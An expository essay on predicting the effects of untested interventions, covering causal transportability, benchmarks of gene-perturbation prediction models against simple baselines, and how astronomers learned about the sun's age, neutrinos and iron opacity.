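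Pearl and Bareinboim write down these assumptions by drawing the causal graph and marking each variable whose rule might differ between the populations. An unmarked variable is assumed to follow the same rule in both. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim, 2013) gives a procedure for deciding from any such diagram whether a result can carry over. If every variable is marked, the trial is of no use in the new population.

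The traits that researchers record often explain little of the difference in results between places. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, examined 680 studies from two projects in which teams at 65 sites repeated social science experiments. They used the results at one site to predict those at another, adjusting for traits such as age, gender, education and political views. The results fell outside the predicted ranges more often than they should have. Jin and colleagues also cite an analysis of welfare-to-work trials in which differences in the recorded traits explained less than 10% of the difference in results between sites.

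But the unexplained differences were often no larger than the differences in recorded traits, once Jin and colleagues had put both on a standard scale. They therefore used the recorded differences to set the width of the predicted ranges, which proved reliable and narrower than ranges based on the worst case. They expect this to work only where teams try to copy one another's methods and recruit similar people. It might not work if one study recruited students and the next only middle-aged people.

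### Knowing that two populations are alike

Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie argue that a trial supplies only one of the premises that a prediction about somewhere else needs. Marcellesi (2016), in *Causation and Experimentation from Philosophy to Evidence-Based Policy*, explains their view with the example of a teaching policy that raised test scores in one school district. To conclude that it will raise scores by the same amount in a second district, one needs three premises:

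- The policy raised scores by that amount in the first district.
- The same rule connects the policy to scores in both districts.
- The other things that the policy needs in order to work, such as good teachers and small classes, are equally common in both districts.

Cartwright and Hardie call those other things support factors. A short circuit can burn down a house only if there is oxygen and something flammable nearby, and a teaching policy may need skilled teachers to work. Even a perfect trial in the first district establishes only the first premise.

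If support factors are more common in one district than the other, the formula of Pearl and Bareinboim can correct for this, but not for a difference in the rule. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, gives the example of extra lessons that help pupils in one place review what they have learned. In another place, classmates look down on anyone who needs extra lessons, and those who attend lose confidence and do worse in tests. Adjusting for the number of pupils who take extra lessons would then make the prediction worse.

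So someone has to find out whether the rule is the same. The philosopher Daniel Steel has described a difficulty with this, known as the extrapolator's circle. To check that a drug works in the same way in humans as in mice, researchers seemingly must learn how it works in humans, and then they no longer need the mice. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper on animal experiments, says that any account of extrapolation should explain how researchers can judge whether an animal is a suitable model when they know only a little about humans.

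Steel's answer is to compare only the late stages of the process. Aflatoxin B1, a poison that mould produces, causes liver cancer in several animal species, though some are much more vulnerable than others. People who had eaten it also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Suppose the poison can affect cancer only through one late step. If it affects that step in humans as it does in the animals, any differences at earlier steps have not blocked its effect, so researchers don't need to compare those steps.

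Khosrowi accepts that this can help explain cancers that have already happened, but doubts that it helps much to predict a new policy's effects. Free insecticide-treated bed nets reduce malaria if people hang them over their beds, but some people use them for fishing. Where nobody has handed out nets, there are no records of how people use them. Handing some out to see would mean running the trial that the prediction was supposed to replace.

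Khosrowi suggests gathering the evidence that is still available by testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking local people what they would do with a net. Their answers may be unreliable, because people can be overconfident about their own behaviour or have reasons to mislead. But if a village depends on fishing and is short of fishing nets, that would be a useful warning that people might fish with the bed nets.

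Marcellesi replies to Steel that the conditions under which a prediction follows are distinct from a method for finding out whether they hold. The three premises give the conditions, and the difficulty of checking them is not an objection to them. He is right about the logic, but a learner that has to act also needs a method for checking the conditions.

A better reply is that evidence of similarity can be useful even when it falls well short of the full answer. Blood tests in the second city might show that old people there break down the drug at the same rate as old people in the first. This makes it more likely that the drug will help 60% of them, but nobody could have worked out that figure from the blood tests alone. The circle is a serious problem only for someone who insists on certainty that the two populations are alike.

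### When people respond to a policy

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas pointed out that people's behaviour depends partly on what they expect the government to do. A rule that held under an old policy may therefore break down when the policy changes. Suppose that in some country

unemployment = 5% − ½ × (inflation − expected inflation),

and that people have come to expect inflation of 2%. In years when inflation happened to reach 4%, unemployment fell to 4%. An economist who had only the figures for inflation and unemployment might recommend keeping inflation at 4% permanently. But people would come to expect it, and unemployment would return to 5%. The country would have higher inflation and no more jobs.

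A short trial can mislead about the effects of a permanent policy. If a government gives some families a monthly payment for a year, few parents will leave their jobs, because they will need those jobs when the payments end. They might act differently if they expected the payment for life.

Lucas's remedy was to look for deeper rules that stay the same when policy changes, such as how people make decisions given what they expect. The equation above is one such rule. It held before and after the change in policy, and an economist who had included expectations would have predicted that unemployment would return to 5%. The remedy is good in principle, but expectations are harder to measure than prices, and people may also change how they form them. Khosrowi makes the related point that learning from similar past policies requires assumptions about whether the new policy will alter the structure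 of the system.

This objection matters most for systems that contain people, or anything else that can predict what the learner will do. It does not apply to the gardener's predictions, because seeds do not anticipate her plans.

### Testing the assumptions

A learner that relies on an assumption to predict untested cases can't have fully tested that assumption. For example, to confirm that 20 switches have separate factors in every setting, it would have to try every setting, and then it would no longer need the assumption. But it can often test an assumption partially.

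The least testable assumption is that people will respond to a permanent policy as they did to a temporary one. The only way to find out is to introduce the policy and leave it in place long enough for people to believe it will last.

Doctors could more easily test the assumption that a drug works equally well for people of the same age in two cities, though not from records of the patients' ages. A trial on 100 old patients in the second city would estimate the share the drug helps with a standard error of about five percentage points. If the estimate was close to 60%, the doctors would have more reason to trust the figure for young patients too, though they would not have checked it.

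For causal imputation, Squires and colleagues provide a statistical test of their key assumption that uses only the existing data. A laboratory can also hide some of its results and see how well the method predicts them. Neither check would reveal a receptor that exists only in a cell type on which nobody has tried the drug.

Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues warn that data can be sufficient to make a prediction by assuming separate factors without being sufficient to test that assumption. For example, as long as none of the probabilities is zero, some set of 20 separate factors exactly fits any results from the 21 settings with at most one switch on, so those results can't count against the assumption. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues think an assumption that the available data can't test is acceptable if there is a sensible theoretical reason for it. The gardener, for instance, might know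 enough about seeds to rule out rot.

Testing even one pair of switches together could show that the assumption is false. There are 190 pairs, so a learner that can't test them all might test 20 at random. If ten of the pairs interact, it will miss all ten about a third of the time. Even testing every pair would not reveal an interaction that occurs only when three switches are on together.

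## Predicting gene changes that nobody has tried

Biologists have tested assumptions like these on genes instead of switches. They predict what a change to a cell's genes will do, then run the experiment and compare the result with the prediction. Biology is one of the few fields that can check intervention generalisation so directly, because a laboratory can run hundreds of these experiments together and hide some of the results from the people making the predictions.

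### Two hundred million pairs

A human cell has about 20,000 genes that carry instructions for making proteins, and some are far more active than others. Tools based on the gene-editing system CRISPR can turn a chosen gene up or down. In Perturb-seq, a widely used method, researchers change different genes in different cells of one batch, then measure how active thousands of genes are in each cell. They compare these cells with untouched ones to find the effect of each change.

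Single cells vary a lot, so researchers average over many. *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, read about 1,000 cells per gene change for a 2025 benchmark. At that rate, changing each of 20,000 genes on its own would take 20 million cells, which is feasible. But there are 20,000 × 19,999 / 2 ≈ 200 million pairs of genes, and testing them all would take 200 billion cells, 200 times the size of a billion-cell atlas. The results would cover only one type of cell. There are also about 1.3 trillion ways to choose three genes.

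### Adding two effects together

Several groups have trained neural networks to predict the missing results. Many are foundation models, which learn general patterns from a large body of data before researchers adapt them to a particular task. These models learned from the gene activity of millions of cells, most of which nobody had manipulated. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods.

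Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used data from an experiment on K562 cells, a line of leukaemia cells, in which other researchers had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs of genes together. Those pairs are 2.5% of the 4,950 possible pairs. The models learned from all the single changes and a random half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs. The team ran this test five times, with a different random half each time.

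One of the simple methods was to add the two separate effects. For each gene whose activity the experiment measured, it predicts

activity with A and B up = activity with A up + activity with B up − activity in untouched cells.

The activities are logarithms, so adding them multiplies the effects. If turning up A doubles the activity of a third gene and turning up B triples it, the formula predicts, without using any data on pairs, that turning up both will raise it sixfold.

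Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues scored each prediction on the 1,000 genes that are most active in untouched cells. They squared the error for each gene, added up the squares and took the square root. A perfect prediction would score zero, and one that was off by 0.1 for every gene would score √(1,000 × 0.1²) ≈ 3.2.

All seven models had substantially larger errors than simple addition. The result was the same for other selections of genes and for a measure that ignores the overall size of the predicted changes. The researchers had also asked the models' developers to check the code for mistakes in how it used the models.

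Addition did well partly because the two changes in a pair mostly acted separately. Of 124,000 measurements (1,000 genes for each of 124 pairs), only 5,035, or about 4%, differed from the sum by more than noise could plausibly explain. The models had the same single-gene results, so in principle they could have reproduced the sum and improved on it. But for most genes, three of the models made the same prediction whichever pair of genes the researchers had made more active.

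If adding the effects of single-gene changes is accurate enough, we could predict the effects of all 200 million pairs from 20,000 single-gene experiments, using about 20 million cells instead of 200 billion. Whether it is accurate enough depends on the purpose. Someone looking for two drug targets that work much better together than apart needs to find the very pairs for which addition fails.

### Where addition fails

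Suppose two changes each double a gene's activity, so that addition predicts a fourfold rise. The interaction is buffering if the real rise is only threefold, and synergistic if it is tenfold. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues classed 2.3% of the measurements as buffering and 0.6% as synergistic. They found no case in which two changes each moved a gene's activity in one direction on their own but in the opposite direction when combined.

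Addition can't find any interactions because it assumes there are none. The researchers therefore compared the models with a cruder method, which predicts that the pair will have no effect at all. That prediction differs most from the sum when the sum is large. Since most interactions are buffering, meaning the pair has less effect than the sum, the method identifies some real ones without any information about how the genes interact. None of the models found interactions better than this method did. They rarely predicted synergy, and were usually wrong when they did.

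The success of adding effects together is therefore good evidence that most effects in this experiment were separate, but it does not help find the exceptions. The experiment also used only one line of cancer cells and changed at most two genes at once.

### Genes with no results of their own

Adding the effects of single-gene changes requires a result for each gene alone. To predict the effect of changing a gene that nobody has tested, a learner must relate it to genes with known results. The model GEARS does this using a database of gene functions, while foundation models use relationships between genes that they learned from large collections of cells.

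*Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (2023) introduced the GEARS model and reported that it did better than another neural network, a method based on a network of genes, and an assumption of no change. The average effect of all the genes already tested would have been harder to beat. Many different gene changes set off the same stress and metabolic responses, as PyTorchKR's *CellGemma* (2026) explains, so the average is often a fairly good guess.

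Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues held out single-gene changes in three data sets and found that no deep-learning model consistently beat this average. Nor did any consistently beat a linear model, which describes each measured gene by a list of ten numbers, g, and each changed gene by another list of ten, p. It then predicts

activity = average + g × W × p,

where W is a ten-by-ten table of weights fitted to the training results.

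The most accurate method was this linear model, using numbers for the changed genes taken from experiments on another cell line. Those genes had therefore been tested before, but not in the cells whose responses were being predicted. These experiments improved predictions more than what the foundation models had learned from millions of cells, most of which had not been manipulated.

*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also found that a simple method beat the best deep-learning models. *Systema*, a study of ten data sets, found that simple averages did about as well as three established models, including GEARS.

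### Disputes over scores and data

Defenders of the large models can object that squared error favours predictions of small changes. Suppose a gene's activity rises by 2 units in half of all experiments and falls by 2 in the rest. Always predicting no change gives an average squared error of 4. A model that always predicts a rise or fall of 2, and gets the direction right 60% of the time, has an error of 0.4 × 4² = 6.4. It scores worse even though its predictions contain some information about the direction, which a constant prediction of no change does not. If the model shrank each predicted rise or fall to 0.4, its error would be 3.84, slightly better than predicting no change.

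*PerturBench* (2024) criticised Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, among others, for relying on squared error alone. The criticism is partly fair in general, but it doesn't change the result for these models. The published comparison also used a correlation that doesn't penalise predictions for being too large or too small overall, and addition still outperformed the models on that measure.

Every known way of scoring these predictions has drawbacks. Huber, Anders and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) pointed out in a talk that scoring every gene lets noise obscure the signal. Scoring only the genes that changed most leaves out the genes that should have stayed the same, so a model could wrongly predict changes in them without being penalised.

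The Arc Institute had similar trouble in its first Virtual Cell Challenge, in 2025. More than 1,200 teams entered. They were given the results of turning down some genes in embryonic stem cells and had to predict the effects of turning down others in the same cells. One of the three scores measured whether a prediction was closer to the right experiment than to the others, and teams found they could raise it by making all their predicted changes larger. Almost every model did worse than the baseline on another score, the average size of the errors.

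Arc Institute concluded that the models did not yet consistently beat naive methods on all the scores, though they had improved at telling experiments apart and at finding which genes change. The winning team combined a neural network with ordinary statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) reports that a regression model first described in 1970 led the contest for a while but finished 15th.

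Data quality matters too. Some experiments fail because the tool doesn't change its target gene, and Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues did not remove these experiments. Turbine's *Correcting Cell Count Bias Improves Perturbation Effect Estimates and Virtual Cell Models* (2026) traces other errors to differences in how many cells each experiment measured.

Cleaning the data can also mislead. *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines* tested a rule that predicts, for each gene, whatever that gene did most often in other experiments. The rule was right 62–80% of the time on curated data, but far less often on the full, unfiltered results. A high score on a curated benchmark may therefore be due more to the curation than to the model.

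Specialists still disagree about whether foundation models help predict the effects of gene changes. In *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) examined the contradictory results and concluded in favour of foundation models. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, considers the question still open and recommends choosing a score that suits the intended use. This seems right, because a laboratory that wants a shortlist of promising genes needs the best ones near the top, and may not care whether the predicted changes are twice as large as the real ones.

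### Moving to a new type of cell

Many human cells are hard to experiment on because they are rare or won't grow outside the body. For its second contest, the Arc Institute therefore asked for predictions about cell lines in which entrants had seen no gene changes. Entrants received the activity of untouched cells and a list of genes, and could train on any other data (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026).

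The final test covered 300 genes in three cell lines. Other researchers had already published the effects of turning down 298 of these genes in two other human cell lines. The task was to predict how a known effect would differ in an unfamiliar cell line.

Illumina, a company that makes DNA-sequencing machines, won Arc's virtual cell contest in November 2026 with a combined score of 0.44 over six measures. The next two teams scored about 0.33, according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). The top five teams all started with real results from other cells and adjusted them for the new cells. One of them also used a large foundation model and combined its output with results from earlier experiments. Two independent researchers came second by cleaning up and combining 222 public data sets, without a foundation model.

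The models adjusted their predictions too little from one cell line to another. The Arc Institute examined ten leading entries on the contest's practice cell lines and found that their predictions for the same gene in different cells had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, where 1 would mean identical responses. The real responses had a similarity of only 0.55. David Burke, who advises the institute on AI, said that current models add little to what one would learn from the real measurement in another cell line.

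The entries also predicted far too many changes. Turning down one gene typically caused clear changes in 22 to 44 others, but the winning model typically predicted about 500. Even if those 500 included all 44 of the right genes, more than 90% would be false alarms. Accuracy fell further in a line of brain tumour cells, where turning down a gene typically changed 102 others, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two cell lines in the final test.

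### The state of the evidence in December 2026

In December 2026 Google DeepMind released CellGemma, a language model adapted to predict how cells respond to drugs and gene changes. It learned from 564 million cells and nearly 16,000 different interventions. Because the average response is already a strong predictor, the model receives it as an input and predicts only how a particular case will differ from it.

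In *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) compared CellGemma with predicting the average in 32 settings whose results they had held back. Repeats of the same experiment never agree perfectly, which limits how well any model can score. CellGemma captured 49% of the achievable signal, while predicting the average captured 33%. The best earlier model for a similarly wide range of tasks captured 31%, less than predicting the average did.

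These are some of the correlations between the predicted and measured changes:

| What was new | CellGemma | Average response |
|---|---|---|
| A pair of genes, each already tested alone | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| A pair with one gene tested | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| A pair with neither gene tested | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| A single gene, in four cell lines | 0.45–0.60 | 0.34–0.56 |
| A single gene, in Virtual Cell Challenge data | 0.16 | 0.11 |
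| A cell line, in the Tahoe-100M drug data | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| A cell line, in the L1000 drug data | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Comparing raw scores across rows is risky because some experiments are noisier and some changes are easier to predict, so the improvement over the average is a better guide. For pairs of genes, the improvement is 0.21 when somebody has tested each gene alone and at most 0.06 otherwise. For single untested genes, it ranges from 0.04 to 0.11. The two rows for new cell lines differ so much that no single figure can describe how hard it is to generalise to a new type of cell.

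One part of the 2025 finding is now out of date, because a large model can beat the average on untested genes, at least on this measure. The margin is modest, and most earlier models still fail to beat the average. The finding about pairs still stands. CellGemma scored 0.74 on pairs of tested genes, but the main comparison by Wang and colleagues does not include addition, the method that beat every model in 2025. Either method's success on pairs of tested genes is also weak evidence of how well it would predict the effects of changing untested ones.

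Wang and colleagues also used CellGemma to look for compounds that could help engineered immune cells kill thyroid cancer cells. These immune cells recognise a protein called GPNMB, but many thyroid cancer cells carry too little of it. The researchers had the model predict the effects of about 15,000 compounds, then tested promising candidates that were not in its training data. Some raised the amount of GPNMB and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, although in one of the three cell lines there was almost no extra killing. A search like this can succeed even if most of the model's predictions are wrong, as long as a few good candidates rank near the top and someone tests them before giving them to a patient.

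## How scientists learned about the sun without manipulating it

Astronomers can't test a prediction by changing the sun, as biologists can by changing a gene. Yet they know the sun's age, its source of energy and roughly how hot its centre is. They learned this through substitutes for intervention, some of which worked much better than others.

### Substitutes for an intervention

Researchers could use a total eclipse to test the two theories about the ice cream, because the moon blocks the sunlight while the season stays the same. An eclipse is a natural experiment, an event in nature or society that happens to provide the comparison a researcher would have wanted to arrange.

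Mikhalevich, in *Intervention and Experiment*, describes how the doctor John Snow used a natural experiment to study cholera in nineteenth-century London. Two companies piped water to houses in the same streets, one from a stretch of the Thames full of sewage and the other from further upstream. Over seven weeks in 1854, cholera killed 315 people for every 10,000 houses on the dirty supply and 37 for every 10,000 on the cleaner one. A household's supplier had little to do with its wealth or habits. Mikhalevich argues that Snow's evidence would have been no better if he had assigned the water at random himself.

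Natural events rarely allow such a clean comparison. The total phase of an eclipse lasts at most seven and a half minutes, and the eclipse also brings crowds into the street, which can increase demand for ice cream for reasons unrelated to the light.

Researchers can also experiment on a stand-in, such as an animal in place of a person or a speck of hot iron in place of the inside of a star. The findings apply to the real thing only if the stand-in resembles it in the ways that affect the result.

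Physicists can experiment on a simulation of the sun in place of the sun itself. They start with a ball of gas, use equations for gravity, heat flow and nuclear reactions, and calculate how the gas changes over 4.56 billion years. They can set any variable in the model to any value, but the results apply to the sun only if the equations are right, and the model will leave out any source of energy that nobody has thought of.

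Researchers can also observe the same object in several independent ways. Dark lines in sunlight show which elements are near the sun's surface. Some meteorites preserve material from the cloud that formed the sun. Sound waves make the surface rise and fall about every five minutes, and their frequencies depend on conditions deep inside. In *Solar chemical composition*, Amarsi and Grevesse (2026) compared the amounts of 52 elements measured from sunlight and from meteorites, and found that 40 agreed to within one standard error. This agreement is stronger evidence than twice as many measurements of sunlight would be, because a mistake in analysing the light would not affect the meteorite measurements.

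### Kelvin's age of the sun

In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, asked how long the sun could have been shining. He knew roughly how much heat it gives off, and he went through the possible sources one by one.

Chemical burning could not explain the sun's heat, because even if the whole sun took part in the most energetic reaction then known, the heat would last only about 3,000 years. Meteors falling steadily into the sun could supply enough heat, but they would have to add about 1/47 of the earth's mass to it every year. If the meteors came from beyond the earth's orbit, the sun's growing pull would have noticeably shortened the year since ancient times. If they came from closer in, they would have disturbed Mercury's orbit more than astronomers had observed.

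That left the heat from the sun's formation. When scattered matter falls together, the energy of the fall turns into heat. For a ball of even density with mass M and radius R, the total is

E = (3/5) × G × M² / R,

where G is the gravitational constant. With modern values, E is 2.3 × 10⁴¹ joules. The sun gives off 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, so this heat would last 19 million years. Kelvin's own figure was 20 million. He thought that up to half of the heat might have escaped while the sun was forming, but also that the sun was probably denser at the centre, which would increase the total. His estimates therefore ran from 10 million years to as many as 100 million. He concluded that the sun had probably not lit the earth for 100 million years, and almost certainly not for 500 million.

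Kelvin used calculations to check whether the sun behaves like materials on earth. If it stored heat like water and shrank on cooling like glass, it would cool by 1.4°C a year, and its diameter would shrink by 1% in 860 years. But shrinking also releases gravitational energy, and a contraction of 0.1% would release as much energy as the sun radiates in about 20,000 years. The sun therefore couldn't be shrinking that fast, and Kelvin inferred that its matter must respond to heat very differently from glass and water.

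He also saw that his list of energy sources might be incomplete. The earth's inhabitants could not expect many million more years of sunlight, he wrote, unless "sources now unknown to us are prepared in the great storehouse of creation". He applied this warning only to his forecast, but an unknown source could also have kept the sun hot in the past.

Kelvin's limit conflicted with geology. In 1859 Charles Darwin had assumed that the sea cuts back a cliff by one inch a century, and estimated that it took 300 million years to wear away the rocks of the Weald, in southern England. Kelvin thought the sea had probably worked faster. He was right about the Weald, whose chalk is at most about 100 million years old, but many other rocks seemed to need more time than he allowed. In *On Geological Time* (1868), he told geologists that they had misunderstood the physical laws involved and needed to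 reform their ideas. By 1887, in his lecture *On the Sun's Heat*, he was arguing that the sun had shone for only about 20 million years.

The missing source was inside the atom. The discovery of radioactivity in 1896 put the old calculations in question, as AIP's *Kelvin Wenner and the ages of the sun and the earth*, from the American Institute of Physics, recounts. In 1920 the astronomer Arthur Eddington proposed that the sun turns hydrogen into helium. Four hydrogen atoms weigh about 0.7% more than the helium atom they form, and the lost mass becomes energy. If a tenth of the sun's mass goes through this process, it releases

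0.1 × 0.007 × M × c² ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴⁴ joules,

where c is the speed of light. That is enough for about 10 billion years. The sun is in fact 4.56 billion years old, more than 200 times as old as Kelvin's figure of 1887.

According to a note in *Kelvin on the sun*, a page on the MacTutor history of mathematics site, Kelvin could not have found the right theory before anyone knew the structure of the atom. That is fair, and his theory was reasonable given the data of 1862, but his confidence is harder to defend. He had ruled out every source of the sun's heat he could think of except one, which did not show that no others existed. Better measurements of the sun's mass or brightness would only have made his wrong answer more precise. The evidence that could have corrected it came from rocks, and he treated the conflict as a reason to doubt the geologists. In 1899 the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin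 instead doubted Kelvin's theory and suggested that atoms might contain enormous amounts of energy.

### The missing neutrinos

Fusion explained the sun's age, but physicists also wanted direct evidence of fusion. Light from the surface could not provide this, because energy takes many thousands of years to get there from the centre. Fusion also produces neutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything and reach the earth in eight minutes.

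In the 1960s the chemist Raymond Davis put a tank holding about 600 tonnes of dry-cleaning fluid in the Homestake gold mine in South Dakota, nearly 1,500 metres underground. Occasionally a neutrino turned one of the fluid's chlorine atoms into radioactive argon. Every month or two, Davis flushed out the argon and counted the atoms.

Physicists measure the capture rate in solar neutrino units (SNU), where one unit is one capture a second for every 10³⁶ target atoms. The physicist John Bahcall's model of the sun predicted about 7.6 SNU, or roughly one and a half argon atoms a day in the whole tank. Over about 25 years, Davis and his colleagues measured 2.56 SNU, or about one atom every two days, with an uncertainty of only about 0.2 SNU. Two-thirds of the expected neutrinos seemed to be missing.

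Perhaps the model of the sun was wrong. Most of the neutrinos that Homestake could detect came from the decay of boron, and the rate of this reaction rises with roughly the 24th power of the central temperature. A centre 4 or 5% cooler would produce only a third as many. The alternative was that the neutrinos changed type on the way. The three types are electron, muon and tau. The sun produces only the electron type, and chlorine captures only that type. If two-thirds of the neutrinos had turned into other types before they arrived, Davis would have missed them.

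More years at Homestake could not have settled the matter. Ignoring small complications, the rate there is

rate = k × N × P,

where N is the number of neutrinos the sun sends out, P is the share that arrive as the electron type, and k is a constant that depends on the tank. If N is a third of the prediction and P is 1, the rate is the same as if N matches the prediction and P is a third. A longer run gives a more precise value for N × P, but neither N nor P is identifiable from it.

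Other evidence began to count against a cooler sun. By the late 1990s, the speed of sound in Bahcall's models matched the speed inferred from waves in the sun to within about 0.2% at almost every depth. Sound speed varies with the square root of temperature, so a centre 4 or 5% cooler would have lowered it by about 2%, unless a difference in composition happened to offset the change.

The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory, two kilometres down a Canadian nickel mine, then measured the two quantities separately. Its detector held 1,000 tonnes of heavy water, in which each hydrogen nucleus has a neutron as well as a proton. An electron neutrino from the sun can turn that neutron into a proton and release an electron. A neutrino of any type can split the nucleus and free the neutron. Counting the first reaction gives N × P, and counting the second gives N.

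These are the predictions and the 2002 results for neutrinos from boron, in millions per square centimetre per second:

| | Electron type | All types |
|---|---|---|
| If the sun makes a third as many as predicted | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| If two-thirds change type | 1.7 | 5.05 |
| Measured at Sudbury | 1.76 | 5.09 |

Both explanations predicted the same number of electron neutrinos, but their predictions for the total differed by a factor of three. The measured total, with an uncertainty of about 0.6, was more than five standard errors above the number of electron neutrinos. The total matched Bahcall's prediction almost exactly, so the model of the sun had been right and the neutrinos were changing type.

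An experiment that used nuclear reactors in place of the sun soon supported this. Reactors produce antineutrinos, the antimatter counterparts of neutrinos, and engineers can calculate how many from the power the reactors generate. In 2002 the KamLAND detector in Japan detected 54 antineutrinos from reactors typically about 180 kilometres away, but its researchers had expected about 87. Because these antineutrinos came from reactors, a mistake about the sun could not explain the shortfall.

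Scientists could also use the change from day to night as a natural experiment. At night, solar neutrinos pass through the earth before they reach a detector, and theory predicts that the rock turns some of them back into the electron type. In 2014 researchers at Japan's Super-Kamiokande detector reported detecting solar neutrinos at a rate about 3% higher at night than by day, though the evidence was weaker than Sudbury's, at 2.7 standard errors.

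### Iron at two million degrees

The models that passed the neutrino test soon had a different problem. Astronomers improved their analysis of sunlight and concluded that the sun contains less oxygen, carbon and other heavy elements than they had thought. In 1998 the standard estimate was 23 grams of elements heavier than helium for every kilogram of hydrogen. By 2005 one estimate was as low as 16.5 grams, and Amarsi and Grevesse now recommend 19.1. Models that use the lower values no longer match the sun's sound waves.

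These elements matter because they absorb light. In the inner 70% or so of the sun's radius, energy travels outwards as radiation, and the more strongly the gas absorbs it, the more steeply the temperature has to rise towards the centre. The strength of absorption is called opacity. At any one frequency, the opacity of the mixture is the sum, over all the elements, of

(amount of the element) × (opacity of the element).

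Solar models would again match the sun's sound waves if their mean opacity were about 15% higher. Their opacity may be too low because they contain too little iron, or because each gram of iron absorbs more than theory predicts. As at Homestake, the observation depends on the product of two unknowns, so we can't tell from the sound waves alone which one to change.

In 2015 researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico reported that they had measured one factor directly. Their Z machine sends 27 million amperes through an array of fine wires. According to Sandia's *‘Iron Sun’ is not a rock band*, this heats a piece of foam to about 4 million degrees, and the foam gives off a burst of x-rays that heats a foil. The iron in the foil reaches about 2.1 million degrees, close to the temperature at the base of the sun's convection zone, the outer layer in which hot gas carries the heat.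 The researchers use magnesium mixed with the iron to measure the temperature and density.

The researchers compare the x-rays that pass through the iron with x-rays that don't. Nagayama (2025), in *Understanding Solar Opacity*, a talk by a physicist at Sandia, explains the calculation:

opacity = −ln(share of x-rays that get through) / (mass of iron per unit area).

Suppose 40% of the beam gets through a layer with 0.0001 grams of iron per square centimetre. The opacity is then 0.916 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.4) divided by 0.0001, or about 9,200 square centimetres per gram. If the original beam was 15% brighter than the researchers thought, about 35% got through and the true opacity is about 10,600. An error of this size was a real concern because the beam's brightness differed by up to 15% between lines of sight.

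The measured opacity of iron was 30–400% higher than theory predicted, depending on the wavelength. At a lower temperature and density, theory and measurement had agreed much better.

Applying this result to the sun takes several further steps. The foil matched the temperature at the base of the sun's convection zone but had less than half the electron density. Iron is also only one of the elements that matter there. Amarsi and Grevesse estimate that iron and oxygen together account for nearly half of the total opacity. The elements and frequencies that matter most change as conditions change deeper in the sun, so Nagayama warns against applying a single correction factor throughout.

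The way that heat escapes makes a further difference. Most of it leaves at the frequencies where the gas is most transparent, much as most of the water leaves a bucket through its largest hole. Physicists therefore average opacity by its reciprocal:

1/κ = Σ w × (1/κ_f),

where κ_f is the opacity at frequency f and w is the weight of that frequency. Suppose two frequencies have equal weight and opacities of 1 and 100. The mean is about 1.98. Doubling the higher opacity raises it to only 1.99, while doubling the lower one raises it to 3.92. A very large error in iron's opacity can therefore have little effect on the sun if other elements block those frequencies anyway. When researchers applied the 2015 measurements to the whole solar mixture, its mean opacity rose by only about 7%, roughly half of what the models needed.

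The team later measured chromium and nickel, which are two places either side of iron in the periodic table. Those results were much closer to theory. Someone who had tested only these two elements might reasonably have concluded that the calculations for iron were accurate too.

Nagayama reports that a better analysis, covering nine firings of the machine instead of three, has since reduced the estimated effect on the sun from 7% to 5%. The old method of analysis had caused about half of the variation between firings. The gap between the measured and predicted opacity of iron narrowed but remained. Between the strong absorption lines, where iron should be fairly transparent, it fell from about 2,900 to 2,700 square centimetres per gram. Because the uncertainty fell proportionally more than the gap did, the disagreement there grew from about five standard errors to about ten.

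Repeating the experiment on the same machine cannot rule out a fault in the machine or method. *The Opacity Project* (2025), a set of new opacity calculations, cites tests at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California that timed how quickly radiation burns through iron and found no sign of a large increase in its opacity. Nagayama, whose team's result these tests challenge, replies that they depend on many properties of iron at once, so errors in two of them could cancel out. He is right that the tests are less direct, but they still give some reason to doubt the largest estimates.

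A better check would be to measure the same spectrum in a different way. At the National Ignition Facility, also at Livermore, researchers heat the sample inside a small gold chamber and use an imploding capsule as the x-ray source. Stray light is a bigger problem with this method than at the Z machine, but the original beam is easier to measure, so the two experiments are unlikely to share an error. Mayes (2025) describes the experiment as a complement to Sandia's and the cause of the disagreement as an open question.

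In July 2026, Zhou, Niu and colleagues published a calculation that offered a possible cause. In *Plasma screening and configuration interaction effects*, they argue that earlier theories neglected two effects. First, charged particles around an iron atom partly shield its electrons from the pull of the nucleus, which makes it easier for x-rays to knock them out. Second, each arrangement of the atom's electrons mixes with others, a process that many calculations simplify. Together these effects raise iron's opacity by 25–30% at the relevant frequencies. They raise chromium's by less, and the new values for iron, chromium and nickel all agree with the Z measurements within the experimental uncertainty.

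This is the best explanation so far, though Zhou and colleagues already knew the results their theory had to match, and they have not yet calculated the two effects together. Their theory also makes a testable prediction. For one important way of absorbing x-rays, shielding adds 14–17% at the density of the Z experiment but 23–29% at the higher density of the sun. Nagayama says Sandia is working towards more extreme conditions.

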